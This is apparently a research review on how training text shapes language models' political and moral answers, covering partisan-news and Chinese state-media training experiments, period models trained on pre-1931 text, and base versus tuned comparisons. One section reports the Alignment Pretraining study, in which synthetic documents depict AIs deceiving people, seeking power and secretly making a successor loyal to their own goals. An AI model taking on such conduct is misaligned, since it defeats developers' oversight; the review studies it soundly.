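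Recent base models have been trained on a good deal of instruction data. *OLMo-Detect* reports that the Dolmino collection for OLMo 2 contains 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a set of older language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that 5% of the model's 100 billion mid-training tokens came from FLAN and 1.1% from Tulu 3 SFT, a set of example conversations for supervised fine-tuning. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that such data are increasingly common in mid-training.

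Web text now includes writing by language models, and some training datasets add more on purpose. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes one such dataset, Nemotron-CC-HQ, which combines real web pages with synthetic questions and answers based on them. *It's All Training* uses an entirely synthetic corpus to teach a model to follow instructions during pretraining, so the model needs no separate stage for this. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model, because nobody can rule out that newer ones such as Llama learned from other models' output.

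All these models still count as base models, but one trained on thousands of chatbot conversations may answer a political question partly by imitating chatbots' opinions rather than those of people online. This also makes it less surprising that Olmo 3 leaned the same way before and after post-training, since its base version had already been trained on over a billion tokens of fine-tuning conversations.

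Pythia offers the cleanest comparison between a model's politics and its training data because its training text is older. It also shows the weakest match between the two, though its many invalid answers could explain this.

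## Adding chosen texts to a model's training

To test whether training text causes a model's leanings, researchers in three experiments added text with a known slant to a model's training. The model's answers usually moved towards that slant, but the size of the change differed greatly. Partisan American news shifted two older models only slightly, while about three million tokens of news scripted by the Chinese government made most of another model's answers about China more favorable to that government.

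### Partisan news and Reddit posts

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of two finished models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan text. They built six corpora of about equal size: left, center and right, each from news outlets and from Reddit. The center Reddit corpus came from nonpolitical forums. They removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful, so the partisan text was fairly ordinary.

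The researchers tested two models on the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test. GPT-2, an early base model, wrote free replies, and another model judged whether each reply agreed with the statement. RoBERTa, a close relative, is easy to question because it learned to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. The researchers added "I ___ with this statement" after each statement and compared RoBERTa's probabilities for words such as "agree" and words such as "disagree".

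The test gives a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. Training RoBERTa on left-wing Reddit posts moved its social score from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian). Most of the other shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news moved them by 0.64 and 0.90. This may be because political arguments on Reddit are more often about social controversies, while news more often covers the economy.

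When the researchers split the corpora into text from before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, most of the models trained on the later text ended up further from the center. But training RoBERTa on more partisan text, or on the same text more times, did not push it to an extreme. Its economic score stayed near the center, and its social score changed without a trend toward either end of the scale.

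Much of the added text probably had little to do with the 62 statements, which would limit its effect on the scores. The prompts also look nothing like a news article or a Reddit post, so a model could get better at predicting the text of a conservative newspaper without answering a questionnaire as a conservative would.

The Political Compass Test is a weak measure of a model's politics, but Feng and colleagues also compared how well the different versions of RoBERTa detected hate speech after training on the same examples. On hate speech against Black people, the version earlier trained on left-wing Reddit text scored 89.8 out of 100, and the version trained on right-wing Reddit text scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the left-wing version scored 85.1 and the right-wing version 86.9. These differences are small, but they suggest that the partisan text changed more than the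 models' answers to the Political Compass Test.

### Chinese state media in training data

The Chinese government sends newspapers scripts to print, which gives researchers an unusually clear way to trace its words through training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to such scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

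They searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset made from web pages. For each pair of documents, they calculated the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences, which is 0 when the documents share none and 1 when they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. They counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match, which two documents with 100 different sequences each would reach by sharing 20. To check the threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs with similarities between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

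The search found over 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese total. Between 3.3% and 24% of documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions matched, while documents about soccer and the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the copies had spread elsewhere on the web.

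The researchers found that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This ratio understates the amount of Wikipedia text, because it counts copies of state text on any website but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested those companies' models for memorization instead. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases especially characteristic of the state texts, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase at temperature zero, and checked whether the model's ending closely resembled the original. Five commercial models produced close matches for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which was at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text.

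A model can sometimes complete a phrase it has never seen if the phrase has only one natural ending. However, the state phrases were harder to guess than the ordinary ones. In a sample of web text, 44% of the ordinary openings always had the same ending, compared with about 6% of the state openings. The commercial models were therefore very probably trained on state text. That doesn't show the text affected their opinions, since a model can memorize a slogan without expressing the same view elsewhere.

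### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

To test the effect on opinions, Waight and colleagues gave extra training to Llama 2 13B, whose original training text contained very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with its own corpus:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, similar in topic, year and length
- general Chinese web pages of similar length, without those that overlapped with the state texts

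The two news corpora contained 41,517 articles each. The researchers trained the model on passages of up to 512 tokens and saved a copy after every 6,400 passages, up to 64,000. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

Every saved copy then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 6,706 example answers, nearly all in English, so that it could respond to questions. The paper calls the comparison model the "base model", but it had the same fine-tuning and lacked only the extra Chinese text, according to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a web page that accompanies the paper. The experiment therefore compares fine-tuned models that were trained on different text before fine-tuning.

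The researchers asked each model 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and had GPT-4o choose the answer more favorable to the Chinese government. If the extra text made no difference, GPT-4o would choose each model's answer about half the time. It chose the answer from the model trained on 6,400 added passages of scripted news almost 80% of the time. Those passages contained at most 3.3 million tokens, less than one part in 600,000 of the roughly 2 trillion used in Llama 2's original training.

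An 80% win rate measures how often the answers were more favorable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer answer counts the same as a complete reversal. Some answers did reverse; for example, the comparison model answered that China is an autocratic country, while the model trained on 64,000 passages of scripted news answered that it is a democracy, not an autocracy. When GPT-4o rated each answer separately as positive about China or not, scripted news again had the largest effect.

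All three corpora, including the web pages, made the answers more favorable. After training on web pages, the model's answers still described China as an autocracy, but they also described its local elections as fair and included the false claim that it has a multi-party system. So some of the shift came from Chinese text in general. People who write in Chinese may think better of the Chinese government than people who write in English, and censors remove a lot of criticism from Chinese websites.

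Comparing scripted with unscripted news is more informative, because both came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar topics in the same years. Scripted articles had a stronger effect, so something about their content or wording mattered, not just the fact that they were Chinese news. But the topic categories were broad, so two articles on "local politics" could be about different things.

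The effect was strongest for questions about China asked in Chinese, weaker for the same questions in English, and much less noticeable for questions about other countries. Among the other languages tested, it was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, and therefore many tokens, with the simplified Chinese of the training text. A model that had simply become more complimentary about governments would not show this pattern. The researchers reached the same conclusions with Llama 3.1 8B.

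This is good causal evidence about two fairly small models. Waight and colleagues say only that the same mechanism is plausible in larger ones, because they don't know how closely their method resembles how companies train commercial models.

### The same questions in different languages

If Chinese state text affects commercial models too, those models should favor the Chinese government more when they answer in Chinese. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer originally in Chinese more favorable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

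The researchers then used language models as judges so they could test more models and questions. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favorable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The difference between languages was larger in each company's stronger model. It also appeared when the researchers used real people's questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party.

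These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, since little else differed, but they don't identify which training text is responsible. Chinese writing that has nothing to do with the state could have the same effect, and so could post-training that is less thorough in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Poland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. They compared answers in that language and in English to 4,941 questions about the countries, their institutions and their leaders. In countries with less press freedom, answers tended to be more favorable in the national language. Where the press was freest, answers differed little or were more favorable in English.

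This last result is a correlation between countries that differ in more than press freedom. For example, there is far less text online in Turkmen and Tajik than in Swedish or Danish, so models are probably worse at those languages. The researchers did rule out the possibility that models are just more positive in some languages. In that case, the pattern should also have appeared in questions about the United States and China, and it did not.

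The paper argues that state control of the media explains the results as a whole better than any rival explanation. This is fairly convincing for China, because the researchers found the state text in training data and showed that such text can shift a model's answers. They did neither for the other 37 countries, so the explanation there relies on an analogy with China.

### Text about how AI systems behave

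Both of these experiments added text to a finished model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch to find out whether training on text about AI systems that deceive people and seek power makes a model more likely to choose such behavior itself. Training from scratch also let them compare the effect of text used throughout training with that of text used only at the end.

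The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of mid-training. Some also trained on synthetic documents, such as mock news articles, research papers and science fiction passages, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. In one set of documents the AI behaves well, for instance by accepting a shutdown, and in the other it behaves badly. When added throughout training, the documents made up about 1% of the text, or 5.5 billion tokens.

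To test a base model, the researchers began the prompt with "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)", then described a situation and offered a good and a bad action, labeled A and B. In one situation, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. They used eight versions of each prompt, with the options in both orders.

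The next table shows how often the models chose the bad action before and after post-training. The post-training figures are for prompts without a system message describing the assistant.

| Synthetic documents | When added | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| None, and most text about AI removed | – | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| AI behaves well | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
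| AI behaves well | Mid-training only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| AI behaves well | After mid-training | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| AI behaves badly | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| AI behaves badly | Mid-training only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| AI behaves badly | After mid-training | 73.5% | 45.7% |

A model that chose without regard to the content of the options would score 50%. The ordinary base model scored close to that, at 44.7%, as did the model trained throughout on text about bad AI behavior, at 50.8%. The rates of 0.9% and 73.5% are much further from 50% and are clear evidence that the added text changed the models' answers.

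The evidence about ordinary web text is weaker. The paper concludes from the difference between 44.7% and 30.9% that existing writing about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed 9.3% of the web documents, including many technical ones that mentioned terms such as "machine learning", and the researchers replaced them by repeating other documents. The two models' training data therefore differed in more than the kind of AI behavior it described.

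The synthetic documents were also close to the test, because the researchers wrote thousands for each of the 2,671 questions behind the table. They kept back another 1,503 questions to see whether the effect would spread. Adding documents about good behavior throughout training reduced the base model's bad choices on these questions from 39.6% to 5.9%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Adding documents about bad behavior throughout training made no difference (40.1%), though adding them late did.

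The effect didn't extend much further. Collections of fictional stories about friendly and virtuous AI characters reduced bad choices far less, even though one contained 880 million tokens. The synthetic documents also had little effect on base models' scores on the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and extraversion. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once because every run was expensive, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

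These questions concern an AI's conduct, not public policy. On the mixture account, the prompt indicates what kind of character is answering, and the documents change the model's prediction of what that character would do. The same mechanism could apply to political opinions.

### Why a small amount of text can matter

The three experiments used very different amounts of text and added it at different stages.

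| | Added text | When | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Partisan news or Reddit posts | After pretraining | Training to detect hate speech or false claims |
| Waight and colleagues | Up to 33 million tokens of Chinese text | After pretraining | 6,706 example answers |
| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 0.5 billion late | From the start, during mid-training or afterwards | About 2.2 million example conversations, then preference training |

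The effect of added text depends less on its amount than on how much other text the model has seen on the same subject. Suppose a corpus of 10 million documents contains 1,000 about a provincial governor, half of them favorable. Adding 1,000 more favorable documents about the governor would enlarge the corpus by only 0.01% but raise the favorable share of documents about the governor from 50% to 75%. If the corpus contained 100,000 documents about a president, half of them favorable, adding 1,000 favorable ones would raise the favorable share to only about 50.5%.

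Chinese state text makes up 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX but as much as 24% of those on some political subjects. Llama 2's training before the experiment included very little Chinese, so it had learned few other views of the Chinese government in that language. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had probably been trained on a great deal of English argument about taxes and abortion, which may be one reason partisan news changed their opinions so little.

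Repetition probably also increases a text's influence on a model. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other text and is used mostly in one country. Government scripts tend to meet the first two conditions because dozens of newspapers may print the same sentences.

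The overall balance of a corpus between left and right may therefore be a poor guide to a model's answers on an obscure subject. A single prolific source could determine those answers, even if the model's views on abortion reflect thousands of authors.

### Why late text may count for more

A model trains on text in batches, and each batch adjusts the same weights, so later batches can undo part of what the model learned from earlier ones. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Text near the end of training is followed by fewer batches that could undo its effect.

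A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the influence of a text halves with every h billion tokens of training that follow it. If a fraction s of the training text is of a certain kind, spread evenly over N billion tokens, then the influence left at the end equals that of this many billion tokens added at the very end:

s × (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−N/h)).

Suppose the chosen texts make up 1% of a training run of 500 billion tokens (s = 1%, N = 500), and their influence halves every 50 billion tokens (h = 50, an invented figure). Those 5 billion tokens, spread through training, would have about the same final influence as 0.72 billion added at the end, because most of the early text's influence would have faded.

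The base models in *Alignment Pretraining* partly fit this pattern. Adding half a billion tokens of chosen text after mid-training changed their answers more than spreading 5.5 billion throughout training. Timing may not explain all of this difference, because the late documents also made up half of the text in a short extra stage, compared with 1% when spread out, and the researchers raised the learning rate again for that stage.

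The models that saw the documents only during mid-training changed more than the models that saw them throughout, although both received the same amount in mid-training and only the latter had seen the earlier 5 billion tokens. With documents about bad behavior, the model that saw them only in mid-training chose the bad action 67.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the model that had seen them from the start. Forgetting alone doesn't explain this difference, because the earlier documents should then have added a little to the effect or made no difference.

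Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. They also found that the model trained on documents about bad behavior throughout made far fewer bad choices early in mid-training, while it was still being trained on more of them. Late text probably has more effect, but steady forgetting is too simple an explanation.

Feng et al. and Waight et al. both added their text after pretraining had finished, so their results probably overstate the effect the same text would have if scattered through a normal corpus. Waight et al. make this point about their own experiment.

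### How much survives later training

Post-training reduced the effect in the AI experiment but did not remove it, which matters because most people use these models after post-training. Before post-training, the model whose training included documents about good behavior throughout made bad choices 35.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Afterwards the gap was 21.7 points, or 28.6 points with the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", which is closer to the wording used for the base models.

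Text added late in training had a stronger immediate effect but lost more of it during post-training. For documents about good behavior, the gap fell from 43.8 points to 19.7 when they were added after mid-training, and from 38.7 to 10.7 when they were added during it. After post-training, adding such text throughout training worked slightly better than adding it last, though it took eleven times as many tokens. A developer who tested only base models would have concluded that adding it last was best.

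When documents about bad behavior were included throughout training, the model made fewer bad choices after post-training than the ordinary model did, 26.9% compared with 34.9%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behavior may represent it more distinctly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. When the same kind of documents were added late in training, the models still made more bad choices than the ordinary model after both had been post-trained. Post-training can therefore shrink, preserve or reverse a slant in the base model.

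The researchers then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of unrelated multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates of bad choices stayed close to their post-training levels and did not return to those of the base models.

The Chinese experiment is a much weaker test of persistence, because its 6,706 example answers are very few compared with a commercial assistant's post-training. When Waight and colleagues translated those examples into Chinese, the scripted news had less effect on answers in Chinese. Post-training in one language may therefore leave opinions in another partly unchanged, which would help explain why commercial assistants answer the same political question differently in Chinese and English.

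## Models trained only on text from before 1914 or 1931

Adding text to a model's training changes only a small part of what it learns from. Several research groups have instead trained models from scratch on only old text, so that they share almost no training text with a modern model. If training text determines a base model's views, these models should favor the positions of their period. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of this. A model trained on text from before 1931 took the opposite side from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 10 of 12 moral questions. But the two models differ in much more than the date of their training text, and it's doubtful that the older text represents the views of people alive in 1930.

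### The models and their cutoffs

Telling a modern model to write as if it were 1905 is a weaker test than training one only on old text, because what the modern model learned from later text is still in its weights. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) measured this with spelling. Polish print before 1918 often used the ending "-cya", which later print replaced with "-cja". When prompted with four old newspaper passages that used only "-cya", a model trained on old Polish text wrote the modern ending 3% of the time, while Bielik, a modern Polish base model, wrote it 45% of the time. Prompts may be no better at removing modern opinions.

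One of the largest period models is talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on web pages from FineWeb.

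The twins differ in more than the age of their text. Software has to read old text from scans, and it makes many mistakes. A model trained on this software's output reached only 30% of the performance of one trained with the same computation on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The two corpora also cover different subjects. Talkie did about as well as its twin on language understanding and arithmetic but worse on knowledge, and removing questions about things unknown in 1930 closed only about half of that gap.

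Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a smaller English model, TypewriterLM, which they describe in *A Language Model from 1913*. A group in Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of models with five cutoff dates, listed in daily.dev's summary of the project.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Text ends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
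| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47 to 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens | 1918 |

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write in *History LLMs*, an article about the Zurich project, that models of this kind more reliably reproduce the beliefs and moral judgments of their period. The article gives no measurements of those beliefs, so the best evidence comes from talkie.

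### Twelve moral questions

To study how contact with a model of the past affects people today, Yakura and colleagues first had to establish the model's positions. They began with about 420 survey wordings, many from old Gallup polls, and a separate list from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions start in 1972. After removing questions about facts and questions that a model trained on text from before 1931 couldn't interpret, they chose eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey. The subjects were married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, spanking, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, premarital sex, same-sex relations, women in high office, gun permits and openly gay teachers.

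The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence with no moral words. For example, a 1969 question about whether premarital sex is wrong became "For a man and a woman to have relations before they are married is". Small details of wording affected the completions. Talkie completed "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as if it were about childbirth until the researchers added the word "deliberately".

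The researchers sampled each sentence 25 times at temperature 1, getting a one-word judgment and then a reason. The reasons almost never repeated, so the researchers took the side the model chose most often as its position. They then picked one completion to represent it, preferring reasons that were coherent and that a participant might be able to guess. Talkie's judgment of the death penalty for murderers was "justifiable", and the reason it generated was that no punishment could be too harsh for such a terrible crime. Its judgment of interracial marriage was "unsuccessful".

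Recording only the most frequent side of 25 answers hides how consistent the answers were, since a split of 13 to 12 counts the same as 25 to 0. The researchers do report that talkie gave answers on both sides about euthanasia and spanking.

The disagreement with GPT-5.5 on 10 of the 12 questions is hard to interpret. The researchers chose the General Social Survey questions from a ranking of how far public opinion had moved, which favors questions on which a period model and a modern one will differ. GPT-5.5 also took no side in 94 of 300 initial answers, so they restricted it to two options. It is a tuned model, probably far larger than talkie, so its positions reflect post-training as well as modern text. It is also unclear which version of talkie supplied the answers, because the researchers describe the historical model as having no instruction tuning in one appendix and as tuned in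 another.

Yakura and colleagues also compared talkie's positions on the eight Gallup questions with the oldest available poll results. Talkie's positions matched the majority on five. Coin flips would match at least five of the eight 36% of the time, so this is almost no evidence that talkie expresses public opinion. The polls are also an imperfect standard because they date from 1936 to 1969.

In the main experiment, 240 people in the United States and Britain each talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5, then predicted its answers to four of the questions and the reasons it would give. They had up to three attempts at each question, with feedback. Their best attempts averaged 4.27 out of 5 for talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5, where a score of 3 or more meant they had picked the right side. People today can guess talkie's positions fairly well after some practice, but this shows only that the positions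 fit a modern idea of the past.

Before and after the experiment, participants rated how much people 100 years ago valued being kind and honest. The rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7 in the group that talked to talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the group that talked to GPT-5.5. So talkie changed people's views of the past, even though its agreement with old polls was little better than chance.

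Some participants also pointed out that talkie endorsed equality in general and then made unequal judgments about particular groups. These conversations were informal, so they are little evidence of how often this happens. An author in 1900 could easily have held both views, so the pattern is not necessarily a sign of incoherence.

### Prejudice after neutral and loaded openings

Kocur trained three small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, most of it from periodicals. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the two larger models continued it in the style of a newspaper column. The middle-sized model described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a common hostile stereotype of the time. The largest wrote what looked like population analysis, with invented figures that put 700,000 foreign Jews in a province with 82,000 Jews in total. But given the opening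 "We are informed from Warsaw that", the largest model wrote a birth notice.

The mixture account predicts a difference like this. Writers who headed a column "The Jewish question" often regarded Jews as a problem, so the phrase, like "death tax", is evidence about the author. A news report from Warsaw could be by almost anyone. But these are single examples, and Kocur didn't count how often openings that name a group lead to prejudiced text.

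Kocur gave the largest model neutral openings, taken from documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group. Of its 2,577 continuations, 320 (12.4%) mentioned such a group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. If those 32 are typical, about 1.2% of all the continuations mention a group in a prejudiced way, but the true figure could plausibly be between 0.4% and 3% because the sample is so small. Using language models to read the rest would not have settled the figure. When five modern models applied the same written definition of prejudice to a slightly different set of 301 continuations, the highest rate they reported was 6.3 times the lowest.

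So a model can have learned a lot of prejudice from its training text and still rarely produce prejudiced text when the prompt is neutral. A survey would miss most of this prejudice if it used only neutral openings, and would exaggerate its prominence if it used only openings like "The Jewish question".

### Whose views old text contains

Some supporters of period models hope to use them as stand-ins for dead people in surveys. A paper by the psychologist Michael Varnum and others, quoted in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s*, argues that the answers of such "faux individuals" could in principle "reflect the psychology of past societies". In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, Poibeau (2026) argues instead that these models capture the structure of surviving archives, not the minds of past populations. On this view, a statement about what the texts contain needs much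 less support than one about what the population believed.

Most people in the past left no published writing. Varnum told Scientific American that the surviving text is skewed towards the educated elite, and suggested that researchers might partly correct for this using what psychologists know about how social class affects people today. That correction would introduce modern assumptions about how class shapes opinion, which a period model is supposed to avoid.

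In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) reports asking talkie about its profession, age and home 70 times. The answers overwhelmingly described men, often in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and "gentleman". This was an informal test of the tuned version, but the answers fit the kind of people one would expect to have written books and newspapers.

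Libraries then decide which published texts to keep and scan. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from one collection of Harvard library books, so the model has learned very little from newspapers. Four-fifths of Kocur's corpus comes from the Jagiellonian library in Kraków. Poland was divided between three empires at the time, and 62% of the scanned documents were published in Austria-Hungary and 23% in the Russian Empire. The Polish National Library has the best collection of the period's press, but none of it is in the corpus because the library's server blocked access when Kocur collected the texts.

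A cutoff also sets only the latest date of the text. TypewriterLM's corpus begins in 1700, and most of it dates from between 1800 and 1900. When Breen asked talkie 100 times what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. In one reply, the American president was James Buchanan and his expected successor was Lincoln. Post-training may have made the answers earlier, because some of the example answers it used came from etiquette manuals, including one published in 1859.

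A corpus keeps the writing of older generations after they die, so the most common opinion in it can differ from that of its most recent authors. Suppose that 30% of nineteenth-century authors approved of married women taking paid jobs and 60% of authors in the 1920s did, and that 80% of the text on the subject comes from the earlier group and the rest from the later one. A model that reproduced this mixture would approve 36% of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6), so it would usually disapprove even though most authors in the 1920s approved.

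Some text from after the cutoff also gets in, through wrong dates in catalogues or modern introductions to old books. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the current one has some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Kocur removed 2.5% of the collected Polish text before training, mostly because it showed signs of a later date, after finding the word "hitler" in 331 documents. The cutoffs still have a clear effect. Luo and colleagues found that several period models were worse at predicting descriptions of historical events from after their cutoff than from before it, while Llama 3.1 8B showed little difference. When Kocur asked the largest Polish model when the Berlin Wall fell, it gave the year 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

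As in the experiment with Chinese state media, a small amount of later text would matter most on subjects that few period authors wrote about.

Post-training can introduce modern opinions more directly. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during preference training, then trained talkie on conversations it had with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this inevitably makes its behavior less true to the period, and an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists after post-training. The judge rated how well talkie followed instructions, not its politics, but it could still have given higher scores to answers that suit modern tastes.

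When tuning TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by limiting each example answer to words from a passage written before 1914, plus common function words such as "the". They still used modern models to write some of the questions and choose which examples to keep. For both talkie and TypewriterLM, the base version is the better test of what the old text taught the model.

### Writing from a particular standpoint

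Researchers often want the view of a particular kind of person, such as a Quaker editor in the 1860s, rather than a blend of everyone who published. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can provide this. They wrote 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930, and each question describes its source. One question asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the answer should fit a 1922 history by the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu, who credited Indians themselves. One of the wrong answers credits Macaulay and comes from an 1882 report by the colonial government. Both are authentic opinions from the period, so a model has to consider who is speaking.

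In one version of the test, the researchers compared the probability a model gave to the real answer with the probabilities it gave to the wrong ones. On questions that call for a short passage by a particular kind of writer, the base version of talkie favored the real answer 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for its web-trained twin. This controlled comparison shows that the training text made a difference. But each question has three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would succeed about 12.5% to 25% of the time. Modern language models also wrote many of the wrong answers, so talkie could have done better than its twin by favoring old-fashioned prose, without distinguishing one period opinion from another.

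In the other version, models wrote their own answers. On the same kind of question, base talkie scored 12.6 out of 100 and tuned talkie 32.9, compared with 71.7 for GPT-5.6. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 descriptions from other questions, its score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so it was using the descriptions. They didn't report this check for talkie. On average, the base version's prose sounded about 30 years too modern for the date requested, and the tuned version's about 13 years.

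Training on period text evidently doesn't teach a model to adopt one position within the period. The modern models do this better but tend to exaggerate, making women too pious and using too many "thees" and "thous". Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model they tested is yet accurate enough for research that relies on the probabilities of different statements.

### A survey of the twins

None of these studies compares how talkie and its web-trained twin answer the same moral or political questions. Yakura and colleagues suggest the twin as a closer comparison for future work, and both base models are available for download from the project's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm.

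Such a survey could give both base models the same unfinished sentences in several wordings, sample each wording many times and report how often each answer appeared. The models' training texts also differ in quality and subject matter, so the survey should include questions on which opinion has hardly changed since 1930. If the models disagreed mainly on questions where opinion has changed, the likely cause would be the views in the text, but if they disagreed just as much on the others, the cause could be scanning errors or differences in subject matter.

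Ranke-4B could provide a finer test. Its 1929 and 1933 versions should share most of their training text, so a difference in their answers about banks or unemployment would be easier to trace to what people wrote during the Depression.

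## Base and tuned versions of the same model on the same political questions

The base and tuned versions of a model share the same pretraining, so any difference in their answers must come from post-training. Aldahoul and colleagues put American survey questions to three such pairs. The base models mostly landed near the political center, while all the tuned versions landed close to strong Democrats. They conclude that post-training either introduces the partisan leaning or greatly strengthens it. In the second case, the leaning would still come from the pretraining text.

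### Three pairs of models and a voter survey

The questions came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters around each national election. The researchers used 46 questions from the 2022 edition, on subjects such as abortion, gun control, health care and the police, and a similar set from 2024. Each question describes a policy, such as a ban on assault rifles or easier permits for carrying a concealed gun. The researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a voter and answer with one word, "Support" or "Oppose".

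The researchers used principal component analysis to turn each set of answers into one score. This method finds the weighted sum of answers on which respondents differ most. For these questions, the sum mainly separated Democrats from Republicans, and it accounted for 32% of the variation in answers in 2022. Strong Democrats averaged about −3.1 and strong Republicans about 4.2.

Each model answered every question ten times, five times with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first. Its most common answer counted as its position. After post-training, every model moved left in both surveys.

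| Model | Points moved left, 2022 survey | Points moved left, 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

In the 2022 survey, the tuned versions clustered around −2.75. All but one of the base versions were within about one point of the average for voters who identify with neither party. The exception was the base version of Llama, which scored −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats.

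The researchers also tested a fourth pair, Mistral Nemo, but left it out of the analysis because its base version always chose whichever option came first, "Support" or "Oppose". For the other three base models, the most common answer was the same in both orders more than 85% of the time.

That check rules out a strong preference for the first option, but not a preference for one of the answer words. A model that answered "Support" to everything would give the same answers in both orders. It could also score near the center, because it would answer "Support" to both the rifle ban and the easier gun permits. Counting how often each base model answered "Support" would show whether this happened.

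The tuned versions, too, changed some of their answers when the researchers reworded the instruction slightly, for example by replacing "pretend" with "imagine". The new answers agreed with the original ones at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for Qwen, 0.62 for Llama and 0.52 for Falcon, so the exact positions of Llama and Falcon depend somewhat on the prompt.

### Measuring how one-sided the answers are

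Aldahoul and colleagues also examined whether each model's answers mostly fell on one side. They coded a conservative answer as +1 and a liberal one as −1, then took the variance over all the questions. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. The squares here are all 1, so if m is the average answer,

variance = 1 − m².

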